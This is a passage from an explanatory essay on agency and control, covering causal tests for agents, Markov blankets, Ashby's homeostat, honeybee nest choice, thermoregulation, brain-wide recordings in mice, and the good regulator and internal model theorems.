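Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they have neither defined reference frames mathematically nor proved their claim. They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which their examples don't fully support. They suggest we might select frames by how well they predict or explain, and by that standard, attributing goals to the rock works poorly.

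If the rock's goal were to reach the valley, it would climb out of a hollow in the slope, as a hiker with that goal would, but it stays there. If its goal is only to move downhill whenever nothing is in the way, the prediction is correct, but we could already make it from gravity and the slope. The goal of convincing observers that it is a rock fits whatever the rock does, so we can't use it to predict anything. The same is true of the reward of zero.

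In physics, a measurement made in one reference frame can be converted exactly into its value in another. A man walking forward at 5 km/h in a train travelling at 100 km/h is moving at 105 km/h relative to the track, and observers in both frames agree on whether he reaches the dining car. Nobody has yet provided a similar conversion rule for agency, so we don't know which facts about agents would stay the same in every frame.

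### Would it act differently?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) tried to replace judgements about agency with an experiment. They define agents as systems that would adapt their policy, or rule for acting, if their actions influenced the world differently.

Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. There is cheese in the right-hand square with a probability of 0.9, and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it intends with a probability of 0.75 and slips the other way with a probability of 0.25. If it tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

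0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

If the mouse tries to go left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.3, so it should try to go right. The odds reverse if the experimenters either usually put the cheese on the left or make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side it was trying to avoid. A mouse that learns about either change will start trying to go left.

The experimenters can also test what the mouse's goal is. If they give it cheese wherever it ends up, it will stop responding to changes in the ice, which shows that its position was only a means to getting the cheese. Like Powers's test with the cursors, this can distinguish between goals that normally go together.

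Suppose someone alters a heater so that it cools the room. When the temperature falls, the thermostat switches the heater on and the room gets colder still. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so by this definition it isn't an agent. But if the designers had known about the heater, they would have wired the thermostat the other way round, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues reach the same two conclusions about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, since the finished policy is fixed but the training process would have produced a different one in a different world. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't have been larger if the pipe had been wider.

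The young squirrel that stores nuts is a mixed case. If someone sawed off the branch it normally used, it would find another way to its store, so it passes the test for the goal of reaching the nuts. If winters stopped coming, it would probably still hoard, so perhaps only the squirrel together with its ancestry passes the test for the goal of surviving the winter.

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) adopts the same basic definition but turns it into a scale. It ranks systems by how they select actions, model the results and adapt. A thermostat reacts to the temperature but has no model of what heating does and cannot adapt, whereas people can imagine what would have happened if they had acted differently.

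The causal test still depends on the experimenter's choices, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. If the experimenter leaves the cheese out of the list of variables, the method will identify the mouse's position as the mouse's goal. The result also depends on the model's level of detail. One common design for a learning program has an actor that selects actions and a critic that predicts how much reward each will bring. A detailed model of this program contains two agents and a coarser model contains one, and Kenton and colleagues regard both as accurate. When a person and a robot share exactly the same goal, however, the method wrongly assigns all their decisions to a single agent.

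The experimenter also has to decide how to inform the system of a change and how long to wait for a response. We can tell a person that the floor is slippery, but a mouse needs repeated trials. A slow learner might look like a thermostat if the experiment ends too soon.

*Discovering Agents* requires separate variables for the rules that govern the ordinary ones, such as the mouse's rule for choosing a direction. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticises this requirement because the method can find an agent in a model with these extra variables but none in essentially the same model without them. The paper proposes a graded measure of how well we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a given goal, which brings the causal approach back towards Dennett's view.

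### Markov blankets

The other main attempt to find agents without choosing a frame starts with their boundaries. It uses the Markov blanket, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in 1988 for reasoning about probabilities. Suppose a burglar alarm responds to movement and to power surges. A neighbour, John, has promised to call if he hears it, but he has tinnitus and sometimes calls when there is no alarm. Once we know whether the alarm is ringing and how bad his tinnitus is, learning whether there was a burglar or a power surge doesn't help us predict whether he will call. The alarm and the tinnitus are the Markov blanket of John's call, the smallest set of variables that makes all the others irrelevant to predicting it.

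A blanket can include things that are neither causes nor effects of the variable we are interested in. The blanket of movement in the house contains the burglar and the neighbour's cat, which cause movement, and the alarm, which movement sets off. It also contains power surges, which can set off the alarm too. If we know the alarm is ringing, learning about a surge makes it less likely that anything moved.

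The neuroscientist Karl Friston gave Markov blankets a larger role in his free energy principle. According to this principle, living things persist by minimising free energy, which is roughly how badly their expectations fit what they sense. In this theory, a Markov blanket separates an organism's internal states from the outside world. The blanket consists of sensory states, which the world influences, and active states, through which the organism influences the world.

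In 2013 Friston simulated a "primordial soup" of particles that affected one another through short-range forces. He recorded which particles influenced which, took the eight most densely connected as the inside, and worked out their Markov blanket. The particles in the blanket surrounded the eight like the membrane of a cell.

Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, argue that the blanket in Friston's simulation resulted largely from his own choices. He set the number of inner particles at eight, and he counted electrochemical influences but not the simulation's mechanical forces. Since all the forces were short-range, it isn't surprising that the particles in the blanket were close neighbours of the eight. Bruineberg and colleagues call blankets in a statistical model "Pearl blankets" and supposed boundaries in the world "Friston blankets". They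 compare confusing the two to treating the contour lines on a map as features of the landscape, such as rivers.

Their best example is the knee-jerk reflex. Nerve cells in the spine can make a patient's leg kick either because his brain sends a command or because a doctor taps his knee with a hammer. In a simple model, the command and the hammer are both direct causes of activity in these cells, so the hammer belongs to the blanket of the brain's command, just as power surges belong to the blanket of movement in the house. Treating the blanket as the patient's boundary would therefore make the doctor's hammer part of that boundary.

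The mathematics alone doesn't determine where the patient ends. If the model seems too crude, we can add that the hammer stretches a tendon, which sends a signal along a nerve to the spine, and the hammer is then no longer part of the blanket. But we could keep adding steps until the boundary was at the chemicals next to the last nerve cell. We stop at the skin because we already think the patient ends there.

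Supporters of the free energy principle have replied to this criticism. Ramstead (2021), in *The empire strikes back*, disputes the distinction between the two kinds of blanket, while Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, see a continuum between blankets as tools and blankets as real features. Another objection is that some interesting systems have no blanket. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) replies that essentially all systems have one if they have enough dimensions. If so, the principle applies very widely, but having a blanket can't distinguish agents from other systems, such as storms.

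*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) argues that many of the objections arise from assuming that blankets are static, and proposes blankets that can move and exchange matter with their surroundings. This may be a better way to identify the boundary of a candle flame, but having a clear boundary doesn't make the flame an agent.

*Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022), a commentary on the dispute, places the Markov blanket "in the eye of the beholder", where the beholder can be the agent itself. To learn what its actions do, an agent has to tell their effects apart from changes that would have happened anyway. A patient whose leg kicks, for example, needs to know whether he or the doctor moved it. An agent may therefore need to draw a boundary around itself, whether or not a scientist draws one.

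### How much depends on the frame

These arguments show that the question "Is this an agent?" is incomplete until we specify the system, the period, and what would count as adapting. More than one answer can therefore be right. "The thermostat is not an agent" and "the thermostat with its designers is an agent" are compatible because they describe different systems.

An observer chooses which goal to attribute to a system, but the system's behaviour determines how well that choice predicts it. Suppose we record whether a boiler is on or off in each of the 24 hours of a day, which takes 24 bits. One observer assumes that the thermostat's goal is to keep the room at 20 degrees and, given the hourly temperatures, predicts the boiler's state correctly for every hour but one. Identifying the exception takes about 5 bits. Another observer assumes that the thermostat's goal is to keep the boiler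 off and is wrong about half of the hours, so his description saves nothing.

The rule "on when the room is below 20 degrees" predicts what a thermostat does as well as any description in terms of goals. A cat can reach a mouse by going round a chair, under a bed or along a wall, and a list of rules for every room and every mouse would be enormous. "It is trying to catch the mouse" covers all of them, and still applies when somebody moves the furniture. This short description works because the cat keeps heading for the mouse even as its route changes, and it would do this if nobody were watching.

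An observer must still choose boundaries and timescales, and some descriptions may work equally well. Anyone who makes the same stated choices can check a result that depends on them, although some researchers infer from arguments of this kind that nobody can measure goal-directedness in AI systems objectively.

However, the fact that an observer can predict a system's behavior by assigning it a purpose is poor evidence that the purpose is intrinsic. Jonas could accept that a naval officer predicts a torpedo's turns very well by assuming its goal is to hit his ship, and still deny that the purpose is the torpedo's own.

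## Does coordinated behaviour need a central controller?

The command thesis claims that purposive behaviour needs one part in charge of the rest. One way to test it is to look for a central controller, a part that redirects the others when it changes but is redirected less by a change in any one of them. A ship's captain, for example, can change its destination with one order, while a deckhand's decision to go elsewhere leaves the ship on course. If the controller is removed, the other parts should still work individually but no longer work together. The central executive in Baddeley and Hitch's model of working memory would be a controller of this kind, and Bateson denied that minds have one.

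### The homeostat

In March 1948, Ashby finished the homeostat at the psychiatric hospital where he worked. The machine, which he built from Royal Air Force bomb-control units, has four parts that coordinate without a central controller. Each part has a magnet that can swing to either side of a central position. The further the magnet swings, the more current that part sends to the other three, which pushes their magnets one way or the other. Moving one magnet therefore moves the rest, and their movements in turn affect the first.

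Each connection has two settings, the direction and strength of the current's push. With some combinations of settings, all four magnets return to the centre after someone displaces one of them, while with others each swing makes the next one larger until the magnets reach their limits.

Ashby arranged for the machine to change its own settings. He gave each unit a switch with 25 positions and took the values for them from a table of random numbers. The machine then works like this:

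1. While a magnet stays within about 45 degrees of the centre, its unit's switch doesn't move.
2. If the magnet swings further than that, a relay closes and the switch moves to its next position, which gives the unit new settings.
3. The machine runs with the new settings for two or three seconds. If the magnet is still out of bounds, the switch moves again.
4. Once the magnet is back within bounds, the switch stops and the unit keeps the settings it has.

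Ashby's homeostat needs no plan to become stable. When a setting doesn't work, it drives a magnet out of bounds, and a switch moves to another setting. The new setting is no more likely to work than the last, but the switches stay put once a setting works. Ashby called this property ultrastability. The machine has four switches with 25 positions each, which gives 25⁴ = 390,625 possible combinations.

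In one test, Ashby used a single unit and reversed a connection by hand, so that its magnet kept moving away from the centre. The switch moved once, and the new setting happened to work. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed before a fourth worked. He also tried complications he hadn't thought of when he designed the machine, such as joining two magnets with a glass fibre so that they had to move together. This made the machine unstable, and it went through more settings until it settled. When he took the fibre away, it became unstable again, because its new settings suited only joined magnets.

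Ashby compared the homeostat with an automatic pilot. If a mechanic connects an ordinary automatic pilot to the ailerons the wrong way round, it responds to a small roll by making the roll worse until the plane crashes. A homeostat connected the same way would also make the roll worse at first, but it would start changing its settings once the roll went out of bounds.

No part of the homeostat reads all four magnets and chooses settings for all four switches, as a central controller would. Each relay responds only to its own magnet. But Ashby chose the bounds, and he pointed out that moving them would change the state the machine ends up in. A central controller is supposed to coordinate the parts and set the goal. The homeostat shows that a machine can coordinate its parts without one, but its goal still came from Ashby.

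### Why the search takes so long

Four magnets settle fairly quickly, but this method becomes hopeless as the problem grows. Ashby imagined a machine that tries ten settings a second, where one setting in ten is stable in any given environment. It will take one second, on average, to find a setting that works in one environment. If the same setting has to work in N different environments, and the chances are independent, the average time is:

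10ᴺ / 10 seconds

For three environments, this is 100 seconds. For twenty, it is more than three billion centuries.

Adding coupled variables has a similar effect. If each of n variables has a chance p of being stable, and all must be stable at once, each trial succeeds with probability pⁿ and success takes 1/pⁿ trials on average. With p at 1/2, four variables take an average of 16 trials, and a hundred take about 10³⁰. These figures are only a guide because real coupled variables aren't independent, but Ashby concluded that a homeostat enlarged to the size of a brain would have practically no chance of settling.

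Ashby's solution was to make the parts less connected, not to add a controller. If each of the hundred variables can keep a good setting while the others are still changing, each needs about two trials, so even setting them one at a time takes only about 200 trials. His example was a learner driver, who can barely keep the car in the middle of the road and swerves towards the pavement whenever she changes gear. With practice, changing gear stops affecting her steering.

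However, parts that ignored one another completely couldn't coordinate. Ashby thought that adaptation requires related activities to affect each other and unrelated ones not to. He thought connections could come and go without the controller that a supporter of the command thesis might say is needed to decide which activities are related. While a variable stays constant, it passes on no changes, so it separates the parts on either side of it.

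The homeostat also has no memory of earlier solutions. If it adapts to one environment and then to another, it has to start again when the first one returns. By contrast, a child who learns two times three doesn't forget two times two. Ashby's machine shows that coordination without a controller is possible, but not that such coordination can produce anything as complicated as an animal's behaviour.

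### How a swarm chooses a nest

In spring, several thousand worker bees leave their hive with the queen and hang in a cluster nearby. A few hundred of the oldest bees, the scouts, look for a new home. When a scout finds a promising cavity, she returns and performs a waggle dance that shows other scouts where it is. Some of them inspect the site and come back to dance for it too. The swarm has only one queen, so it has to agree on one site.

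In *Stop signals provide cross inhibition in collective decision-making by honeybee swarms*, Seeley, Visscher and colleagues (2012) studied how scouts discourage each other from dancing. To give a stop signal, a scout butts her head against a dancer and vibrates for about a fifth of a second. In close-up recordings of 40 dancers, 23 received a total of 109 stop signals from 40 different bees. These dancers stopped an average of 36 seconds after the first signal. *Responsiveness to inhibitory signals changes as a function of colony size* (2021) notes that a single stop signal is unlikely to end a dance, but that the signals have a cumulative effect.

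Seeley and colleagues then took two swarms, one at a time, to an island with no natural nesting cavities and gave each a choice between two identical boxes. They marked scouts that visited one box with pink paint and those that visited the other with yellow. While the swarms were choosing, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts that had visited the other box and only 24 from scouts that had visited their own. Once a swarm had chosen and was preparing to fly, this preference disappeared, with 185 signals coming from scouts that had visited the other box and 210 from scouts that had visited the dancer's own.

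Two more swarms had only one box to consider. Before they settled on it, 26% of their dancers received stop signals, compared with 66% when there were two boxes. We would expect this difference if scouts use the signals mainly against rivals.

To see why it matters whom the scouts stop, suppose that 30 scouts are dancing for the pink box, 20 are dancing for the yellow box, and 50 are undecided. When a pink scout meets a yellow one, each is equally likely to stop the other, so both sides lose the same number, say 5. That leaves 25 dancing for pink and 15 for yellow. If the 10 scouts who stopped then follow dances at random, about 6 will join the pink side and 4 the yellow side. The count is then 31 to 19, so pink's lead has grown from 10 to 12.

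If scouts stopped any dancer they met, pink would lose 6 dancers and yellow 4. Recruitment through dances alone would replace those losses exactly and keep pink's lead at 10. The lead would shrink, though, because some scouts find a box without following a dance, and these divide evenly between identical boxes.

Seeley and colleagues found the same difference in their mathematical models. When scouts stopped dancers indiscriminately, a swarm with two equal boxes got stuck with the same number of scouts for each box. When scouts stopped only their rivals, and did so often enough, the swarm settled on one of the boxes at random. If one box was sufficiently better, the swarm settled on it.

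A controller here would be a bee that compared the boxes and told the others where to go. The queen doesn't do this, and at least 46 different bees signalled against rival dancers during the choice. Each only had to respond to the dance in front of her. Unlike the homeostat, whose goal Ashby set, the swarm had no one outside it setting its goal, although natural selection presumably shaped what scouts look for in a cavity.

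The evidence that stop signals make dancers stop comes mostly from timing. The signals were concentrated near the ends of dances, even long ones, which would be surprising if bees just received more of them the longer they danced. A more direct test would be to artificially vibrate the bees dancing for one box and see whether the swarm chose the other. Only a few hundred scouts make the decision, and several thousand other bees go along with it.

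### Body temperature without a single set point

People often use the thermostat to explain how the body stays warm. *Fundamental Concepts of Human Thermoregulation and Adaptation to Heat* (2020) describes a thermostat mechanism in the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain. On this account, the mechanism receives information about temperature and coordinates heat gain and loss around a set point, the reference value for core body temperature.

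The physiologist Andrej Romanovsky rejected this picture in 2007. *Thermoregulation as a non-unified system* (2017) quotes his alternative, in which "independent thermoeffector loops", each with its own incoming and outgoing nerve pathways, regulate body temperature. A thermoeffector is anything the body uses to change its temperature, such as shivering, sweating or moving into the shade. The loops are coordinated because each affects and responds to the same body temperature. They don't need to combine their readings into one overall temperature or compare it with a set point.

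Imagine a body in which shivering starts below 36.5°C and adds 10 units of heat for every degree below that. Sweating starts above 37°C and removes 10 units for every degree above it. In a cold room that takes away 4 units, the body settles at 36.1°C. In a hot room that adds 4 units, it settles at 37.4°C. A doctor who saw both readings might infer a thermostat set at about 36.8°C, but neither loop contains that number. The loops don't work against each other, because the body never shivers and sweats at the same time.

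*Human thermal perception and time of day* (2021) says that researchers no longer regard the hypothalamus as the sole controller of body temperature, and mentions the discovery of temperature sensors in the brainstem and spinal cord. But the sensors' locations don't show whether there is more than one controller, because sensors in many places can send signals to a single controller, just as thermometers in every room of a building can be connected to one thermostat.

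Removing the supposed thermostat is a better test. In 1970, Satinoff and Rutstein reported on rats with damage to the front of the hypothalamus, where most accounts place the thermostat. In the cold, these rats could no longer keep warm by automatic responses such as shivering. But when they had a lever that turned on a heat lamp, they pressed it enough to keep their temperature close to normal. So at least one loop could work without the part that was supposed to control it. Explaining the lever-pressing by a second thermostat would mean giving up the idea of a single controller.

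Fever is harder to explain on Romanovsky's view. A person who is getting a fever shivers at 37°C, feels cold and pulls up the blankets until her temperature reaches, say, 39°C. An infection could cause all of this by raising a single set point, but if there are several independent loops, something has to shift them all in the same direction. Prostaglandin E2, which the body releases during an infection, could do this by changing the thresholds of several loops, without any part of the brain comparing the body's temperature with a target. However, prostaglandin E2 produces fever mainly by acting on a small area at the front of the hypothalamus, so this area has more influence than other parts of the system, even if it isn't a thermostat.

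### A choice recorded across the brain

A mouse turning a wheel for water is closer to what people usually mean by purposive behaviour. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration between neuroscience laboratories, recorded from almost the whole brain while mice did this. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) covers 139 mice in 12 laboratories. The researchers inserted fine probes 699 times, reaching 279 brain areas, and recorded 621,733 units, of which 75,708 met strict criteria for being single neurons.

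In each trial, a striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse had to bring it to the centre by turning a wheel with its front paws. The mouse got a drop of water if it was right, and a burst of noise and a delay if it was wrong. The patch appeared on one side 80% of the time for a stretch of trials, then more often on the other side. In some trials the patch was invisible, so the mouse could only guess the side based on where recent patches had appeared. Mice were right in 81.4% of all trials and 58.7% of those with an invisible patch.

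Meshulam and colleagues found some of the earliest signs of the choice at nearly the same time in the thalamus and parts of the cortex, and then in many other areas. If one small region made the decision and passed it on, we might expect information about the choice to appear there first and only later in the areas that control movement. In the 100 milliseconds before the wheel moved, the activity of about 4% of neurons depended on which way the mouse was about to turn it. Some of the strongest signals were in the midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum, not in the frontal cortex, where most people would look for a central controller.

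Information about the patch's side was less widespread. Only about 0.5% of neurons distinguished left from right in the first 100 milliseconds. It reached the visual thalamus after about 34 milliseconds and the primary visual cortex after about 42, but took 100 to 120 milliseconds to appear in parts of the midbrain and hindbrain. Other information was more widespread. Researchers could work out the wheel's speed from activity in 163 of the 201 regions they analysed, and could tell whether the mouse had just received water from activity in nearly all of them.

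Meshulam and colleagues conclude that their data rule out a model in which only a few brain systems are responsible for a given behaviour. The recordings don't justify so strong a conclusion. When one part of the brain sends a movement command to the muscles, it often sends copies to other parts so that they can prepare for the consequences. Recordings from those parts would then reflect the mouse's choice even if those parts had no influence on it. They acknowledge that some of the choice signals may be such copies, and that the data can't show what each system contributes. Much of the activity after a reward may also come from licking, since the activity rose and fell about ten times a second in step with the mouse's tongue.

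Information about a choice can be spread widely across a brain even if only a small part of the brain controls the choice. Similarly, if a chief executive alone decided to move a company to Leeds and then emailed every employee about it, someone who read all the inboxes would find the decision in every one.

### Frontal damage

The strongest evidence for a central controller in people comes from patients with frontal lobe damage. The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice tested planning with a puzzle called the Tower of London. The player moves three coloured beads, one at a time, between three pegs of different heights to match a target arrangement in as few moves as possible. Sometimes a bead has to go to the wrong peg first, so the player must think ahead. In 1982, Shallice reported that patients with damage to the front of the left hemisphere did worse than patients with damage elsewhere.

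Everyday tasks can reveal difficulties that intelligence tests miss. In 1991, Shallice and Paul Burgess described three patients with frontal damage from head injuries who did well on intelligence tests but had great difficulty organising their lives. Shallice and Burgess sent them to a shopping street with a list of errands, such as buying a loaf of bread and being at a certain place at a certain time, and a few simple rules to follow. The patients could do any one of these things without help, but they worked less efficiently than healthy people, broke more rules and left more errands undone.

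The patients could walk, talk, read and pay for things, but had trouble fitting these activities into a plan. A general loss of ability probably doesn't explain this, because they did well on difficult tests in which an examiner told them what to do next. This pattern is close to what we would expect if an injury removed a controller but left the parts it commands intact.

However, a blow to the head rarely damages only the frontal lobes. The frontal lobes also connect to much of the rest of the brain, so damage to them could disrupt coordination even if they didn't control it, just as closing a busy railway junction disrupts trains that nobody at the junction controls.

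Frontal damage doesn't always cause the same problems either. In 2007, Donald Stuss and Michael Alexander argued that damage in different places impairs separate abilities, including starting a task, setting up its rules and checking for errors. *Reasoning, cognitive control, and moral intuition* (2012) reviews evidence that executive control depends on several systems rather than one. The frontal lobes may still have a special role in control, but these findings count against there being a single executive inside them.

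### Neurons that trigger whole behaviours

In some animals, one or two neurons really can set off an entire action. If something taps a crayfish on the abdomen, it flips its tail and shoots away within a fraction of a second. Two large neurons called the lateral giants, which run along its nerve cord, trigger this escape. In 1978, Irving Kupfermann and Klaudiusz Weiss proposed three conditions that a neuron must meet to count as a "command neuron":

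- It fires when the animal performs the behaviour normally.
- Making it fire produces the whole behaviour.
- Preventing it from firing stops the behaviour from happening.

The lateral giants come about as close as any neurons to meeting these conditions. Making one of them fire produces a tail flip. In 1981, Olson and Krasne used electric current to stop the lateral giants from firing, which blocked the rapid escape that these neurons normally trigger.

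Yet activity elsewhere in the crayfish affects whether the lateral giants fire. When someone holds a crayfish firmly, signals from further forward in its nervous system inhibit the lateral giants, and a tap is much less likely to make it flip its tail. A crayfish can escape threats in front of it using a different pair of giant neurons, and can swim away more slowly without using either pair. The lateral giants control the muscles in one kind of escape, but they don't determine whether the crayfish feeds, fights or hides.

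Mice are a more impressive case, because attacking another animal takes a long series of movements that depend on what the other animal does. In 2011, Dayu Lin, David Anderson and colleagues used light to stimulate neurons in a small part of the hypothalamus of male mice. The mice attacked males, females and even an inflated glove, and silencing the neurons made them less aggressive. This small group of cells did much of what an executive is supposed to do, because it changed what the whole animal was trying to do while the rest of the brain worked out how to do it.

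But the light was less effective once a male had started mating, so other circuits could override these neurons. Separate groups of cells also promote feeding, mating and fleeing. If each group can take over the body when it is active enough, and can inhibit the others, the animal has several controllers that compete with one another, much as the scouts for the two nest boxes do. This competition would explain why the mouse usually does one thing at a time without another controller above these groups, although it doesn't show that the mouse lacks one.

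### Control without controllers

*Control without Controllers*, a 2017 paper by Benjamin Eisenreich, Rei Akaishi and Benjamin Hayden, applied this kind of reasoning to executive control in general. Psychologists usually assume that some brain areas handle perception, memory and movement, while others specialise in controlling them. Eisenreich, Akaishi and Hayden suggested that there may be no specialised controllers, and that control could emerge from interactions between areas that also handle perception, memory or movement.

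In the Stroop test, people have to name the colour of the ink when, for example, the word "red" is printed in green. The usual explanation of how they do this is that a control area maintains the instruction and strengthens the signals about colour until they are stronger than the signals about the word. On a distributed account, the instruction slightly changes the state of many areas. Areas that process colour, words and speech then influence one another until one answer dominates, as happens with the scouts in a swarm.

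*Developmental increases in white matter network controllability support a growing diversity* (2017) contrasts traditional models, which gave special importance to the prefrontal cortex, the anterior cingulate, the parietal cortex and the brainstem, with other researchers' view that control is spread very broadly. Even the traditional models involve several areas, so the disagreement is partly about how many areas exercise control and how specialised they are.

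Specialised neurons are one reason to resist the distributed account. *Functional architecture of executive control and associated event-related potentials in macaques* (Sajad, Errington and Schall, 2022) reports recordings from part of the medial frontal cortex of monkeys doing a task that sometimes required them to cancel an eye movement at the last moment. Some neurons responded to the conflict between moving and not moving. Others, mostly in the upper layers of the cortex, stayed active to maintain the goal until the monkey was free to look where it liked. This activity looks much like that of a control system, but the evidence comes from recordings, so it is open to the same objection as the recordings from mice.

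Park, O'Reilly Sparks and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive control of behavior and hippocampal information processing without medial prefrontal cortex*, describe cognitive control in rats whose medial prefrontal cortex had been removed. Many researchers consider that area essential for cognitive control, but these results show it isn't indispensable, at least for the kind of control they studied. Control could still have a centre elsewhere, and a rat's medial prefrontal cortex isn't equivalent to the whole of the human frontal lobes.

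Marche, Trudel and colleagues (2026) take a position between the two in *Interaction and functional specialization across a distributed neural circuit*. They attribute flexible task control in macaques to a circuit whose parts interact but have specialised roles. This would fit most of the evidence from frontal damage. But if Eisenreich, Akaishi and Hayden's proposal also allows some areas to specialise in keeping goals in mind or resolving conflicts, it is hard to see how it differs from a traditional view with several controllers. To be distinct, their proposal has to predict that no area's loss would destroy control but spare perception, memory and movement. Shallice and Burgess's patients are a serious difficulty for that prediction.

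### How to tell control from activity

To find out what controls a system, researchers have to change parts of it and see what else changes. The simplest intervention is to silence one region briefly. In the wheel task, they could do this after the patch appears but before the mouse moves. If the mouse then turns the wheel normally but often in the wrong direction, the region contributes to the choice. If the mouse can't turn the wheel at all, the region may only be carrying out decisions made elsewhere.

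Meshulam and colleagues mention earlier studies in which silencing regions that seemed to be involved in a decision had little effect on behaviour. The silenced region might only receive a copy of the decision, or another region might be able to do the same job. If either of two regions is enough, silencing them one at a time will suggest that neither matters, so researchers also have to silence them together. Nobody has tried every pair because the 201 regions in the brain-wide map form 20,100 pairs.

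The length of the intervention also matters. After permanent damage, other areas may take over during the following weeks, which can hide what the lost area used to do. Sudden silencing leaves no time for this, but it can disturb healthy areas that depend on signals from the silenced area, making that area seem more important than it is. If both methods give the same answer, that answer is more likely to be right.

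A region may be necessary for a behaviour without controlling it. The mill engine stops if its boiler bursts, but the boiler doesn't govern the engine's speed. To identify a controller, researchers would have to alter a region's activity, not just remove the region, and look for an asymmetry like the one between the captain and the deckhand.

Researchers could train mice on two rules, with a tone signalling whether to bring the patch to the centre or push it off the screen. While a mouse was following the first rule, they could stimulate one brain region with the activity pattern that normally accompanies the second. That region would be a central controller for this task if the other regions then switched to the second rule, the mouse pushed the patch away, and stimulating any of the other regions had no such effect. The mouse's brain would be working more like a swarm if several regions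 could each switch the rest, or if the switch required stimulating many regions at once.

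## Must a system represent its goal or model its world?

A system might represent its goal, the world in which it pursues that goal, both or neither. If stimulating a brain region switched a mouse from one task rule to another, we would know that the region controls the task, but not whether its activity represents anything in the way a chart represents a coast. Cyberneticians and control theorists tried to prove that anything that regulates well must model what it regulates, so most of the mathematics is about modelling the world.

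### How much a regulator has to register

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby treated regulation as a game. One player picks a disturbance, the regulator sees it and picks a response, and a table gives the outcome. The regulator tries to keep the number of different outcomes small.

Suppose eight disturbances would produce eight different outcomes if the regulator always gave the same response, whichever response that was. If the regulator has two responses, at most two disturbances can lead to the same outcome, one for each response. The eight disturbances must therefore produce at least 8/2 = 4 different outcomes. With four responses the minimum is two, and with eight it is one.

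Ashby called this the law of requisite variety. Measured in bits, it is:

variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses

Eight disturbances have 3 bits of variety and two responses have 1 bit, so there must be at least four outcomes, or 2 bits.

The condition about different outcomes matters because something passive often absorbs disturbances. A tortoise's shell, for example, makes many kinds of blows and bites equally harmless. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a web page, subtracts a further term for this buffering. If the eight disturbances fall into four pairs under each response, and both disturbances in a pair lead to the same outcome, this term is 1 bit. Two responses could then reduce the outcomes to two.

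Ashby contrasted the tortoise with a fencer who wears no armour and has to see each thrust coming. A regulator like the fencer can't remove more variety than it can take in and act on. No invention could get round this limit, because it follows from how outcomes can be arranged in a table.

Ashby's law sets a minimum for the regulator's variety but doesn't guarantee success. A photographer whose twenty subjects all need different exposures must have a camera with at least twenty settings, but she can still choose the wrong ones. Alicea, Hough and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems*, read the law as requiring similar amounts of variety in the regulator and the system, and warn against regulators with far too many states. Ashby's law sets no upper limit, though their warning may be good engineering advice. The law also doesn't explain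 where goals come from, since Ashby assumed throughout the book that something outside the regulator had already fixed the goal.

### "Every good regulator"

Fourteen years later, in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970), Ashby and the engineer Roger Conant went further and tried to show that good regulation requires models. If they were right, a brain that regulates well enough to keep an animal alive would have to form models of the animal's surroundings.

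They counted regulation as optimal when the outcomes have the lowest possible entropy, Shannon's measure of how unpredictable they are. Their theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response to the same state of the system. The proof goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes gives one response to a certain state and sometimes another, and the two responses lead to different outcomes.
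2. Make the response that leads to the commoner outcome a little more frequent. The outcomes become more unequal, so their entropy falls. For example, two outcomes that occur 60% and 40% of the time have an entropy of 0.97 bits, while at 70% and 30% they have 0.88.
3. The entropy of an optimal regulator's outcomes can't fall any further, so the supposition was false. All the responses it gives to one state must lead to the same outcome.
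4. The regulator can therefore drop all but one of those responses and do just as well. Once it has done this for every state, it has exactly one response to each.

"Model" here means only a rule that assigns one response to each state of the system. In this sense, a driver who always stops at red and goes at green is a model of the traffic light. Because the rule doesn't have to distinguish between states, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object in *General agents contain world models* that a regulator that does the same thing in every state would also count as a model. Conant and Ashby conceded that some optimal regulators are not models, although they called these unnecessarily complex.

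The theorem also omits the goal. A water bath that always boils has the same outcome every time, so the entropy of its outcomes is zero, just as it would be if the bath always stayed at 37 degrees. Conant and Ashby mentioned other standards of success, such as whether the outcome belongs to a set of good ones, but their proof uses entropy, so it can't show that a regulator represents its goal.

### The internal model principle

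Conant and Ashby thought that correcting errors was a primitive way to regulate, because an error has to occur first. They described a cow in a stream of icy air. Nerves in its skin sense the cold, and its brain gets warmer without cooling first. But an error-correcting loop can remove some errors completely, and control theorists found that it needs a particular kind of model to do so.

Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published the internal model principle in 1976. As Wonham puts it informally in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (2018), a good controller contains a model of whatever generates the signals it has to track.

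The simplest case is a governor in Maxwell's narrower sense, which adds up the error over time. With y for the accumulated error and G for the strength of the correction based on it, we can write:

dy/dt = v − V

M · dv/dt = P − R − F(v − V) − G·y

If the machine settles, both left sides are zero, so the speed v is exactly V and G·y equals P − R. If the driving power exceeds the resistance by 10 units and G is 2, y settles at 5, and the correction of 10 units cancels the excess. Because the total y stays at 5 once the error has gone, the governor can keep producing a constant correction with no error. It contains a model of a constant disturbance in the sense that it can generate one.

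If the load rises and falls every four seconds, as it might if the engine drove a large saw, a running total would lag behind the load and the speed would keep wobbling. To cancel the wobble completely, the controller needs a part that can oscillate every four seconds without any error to drive it.

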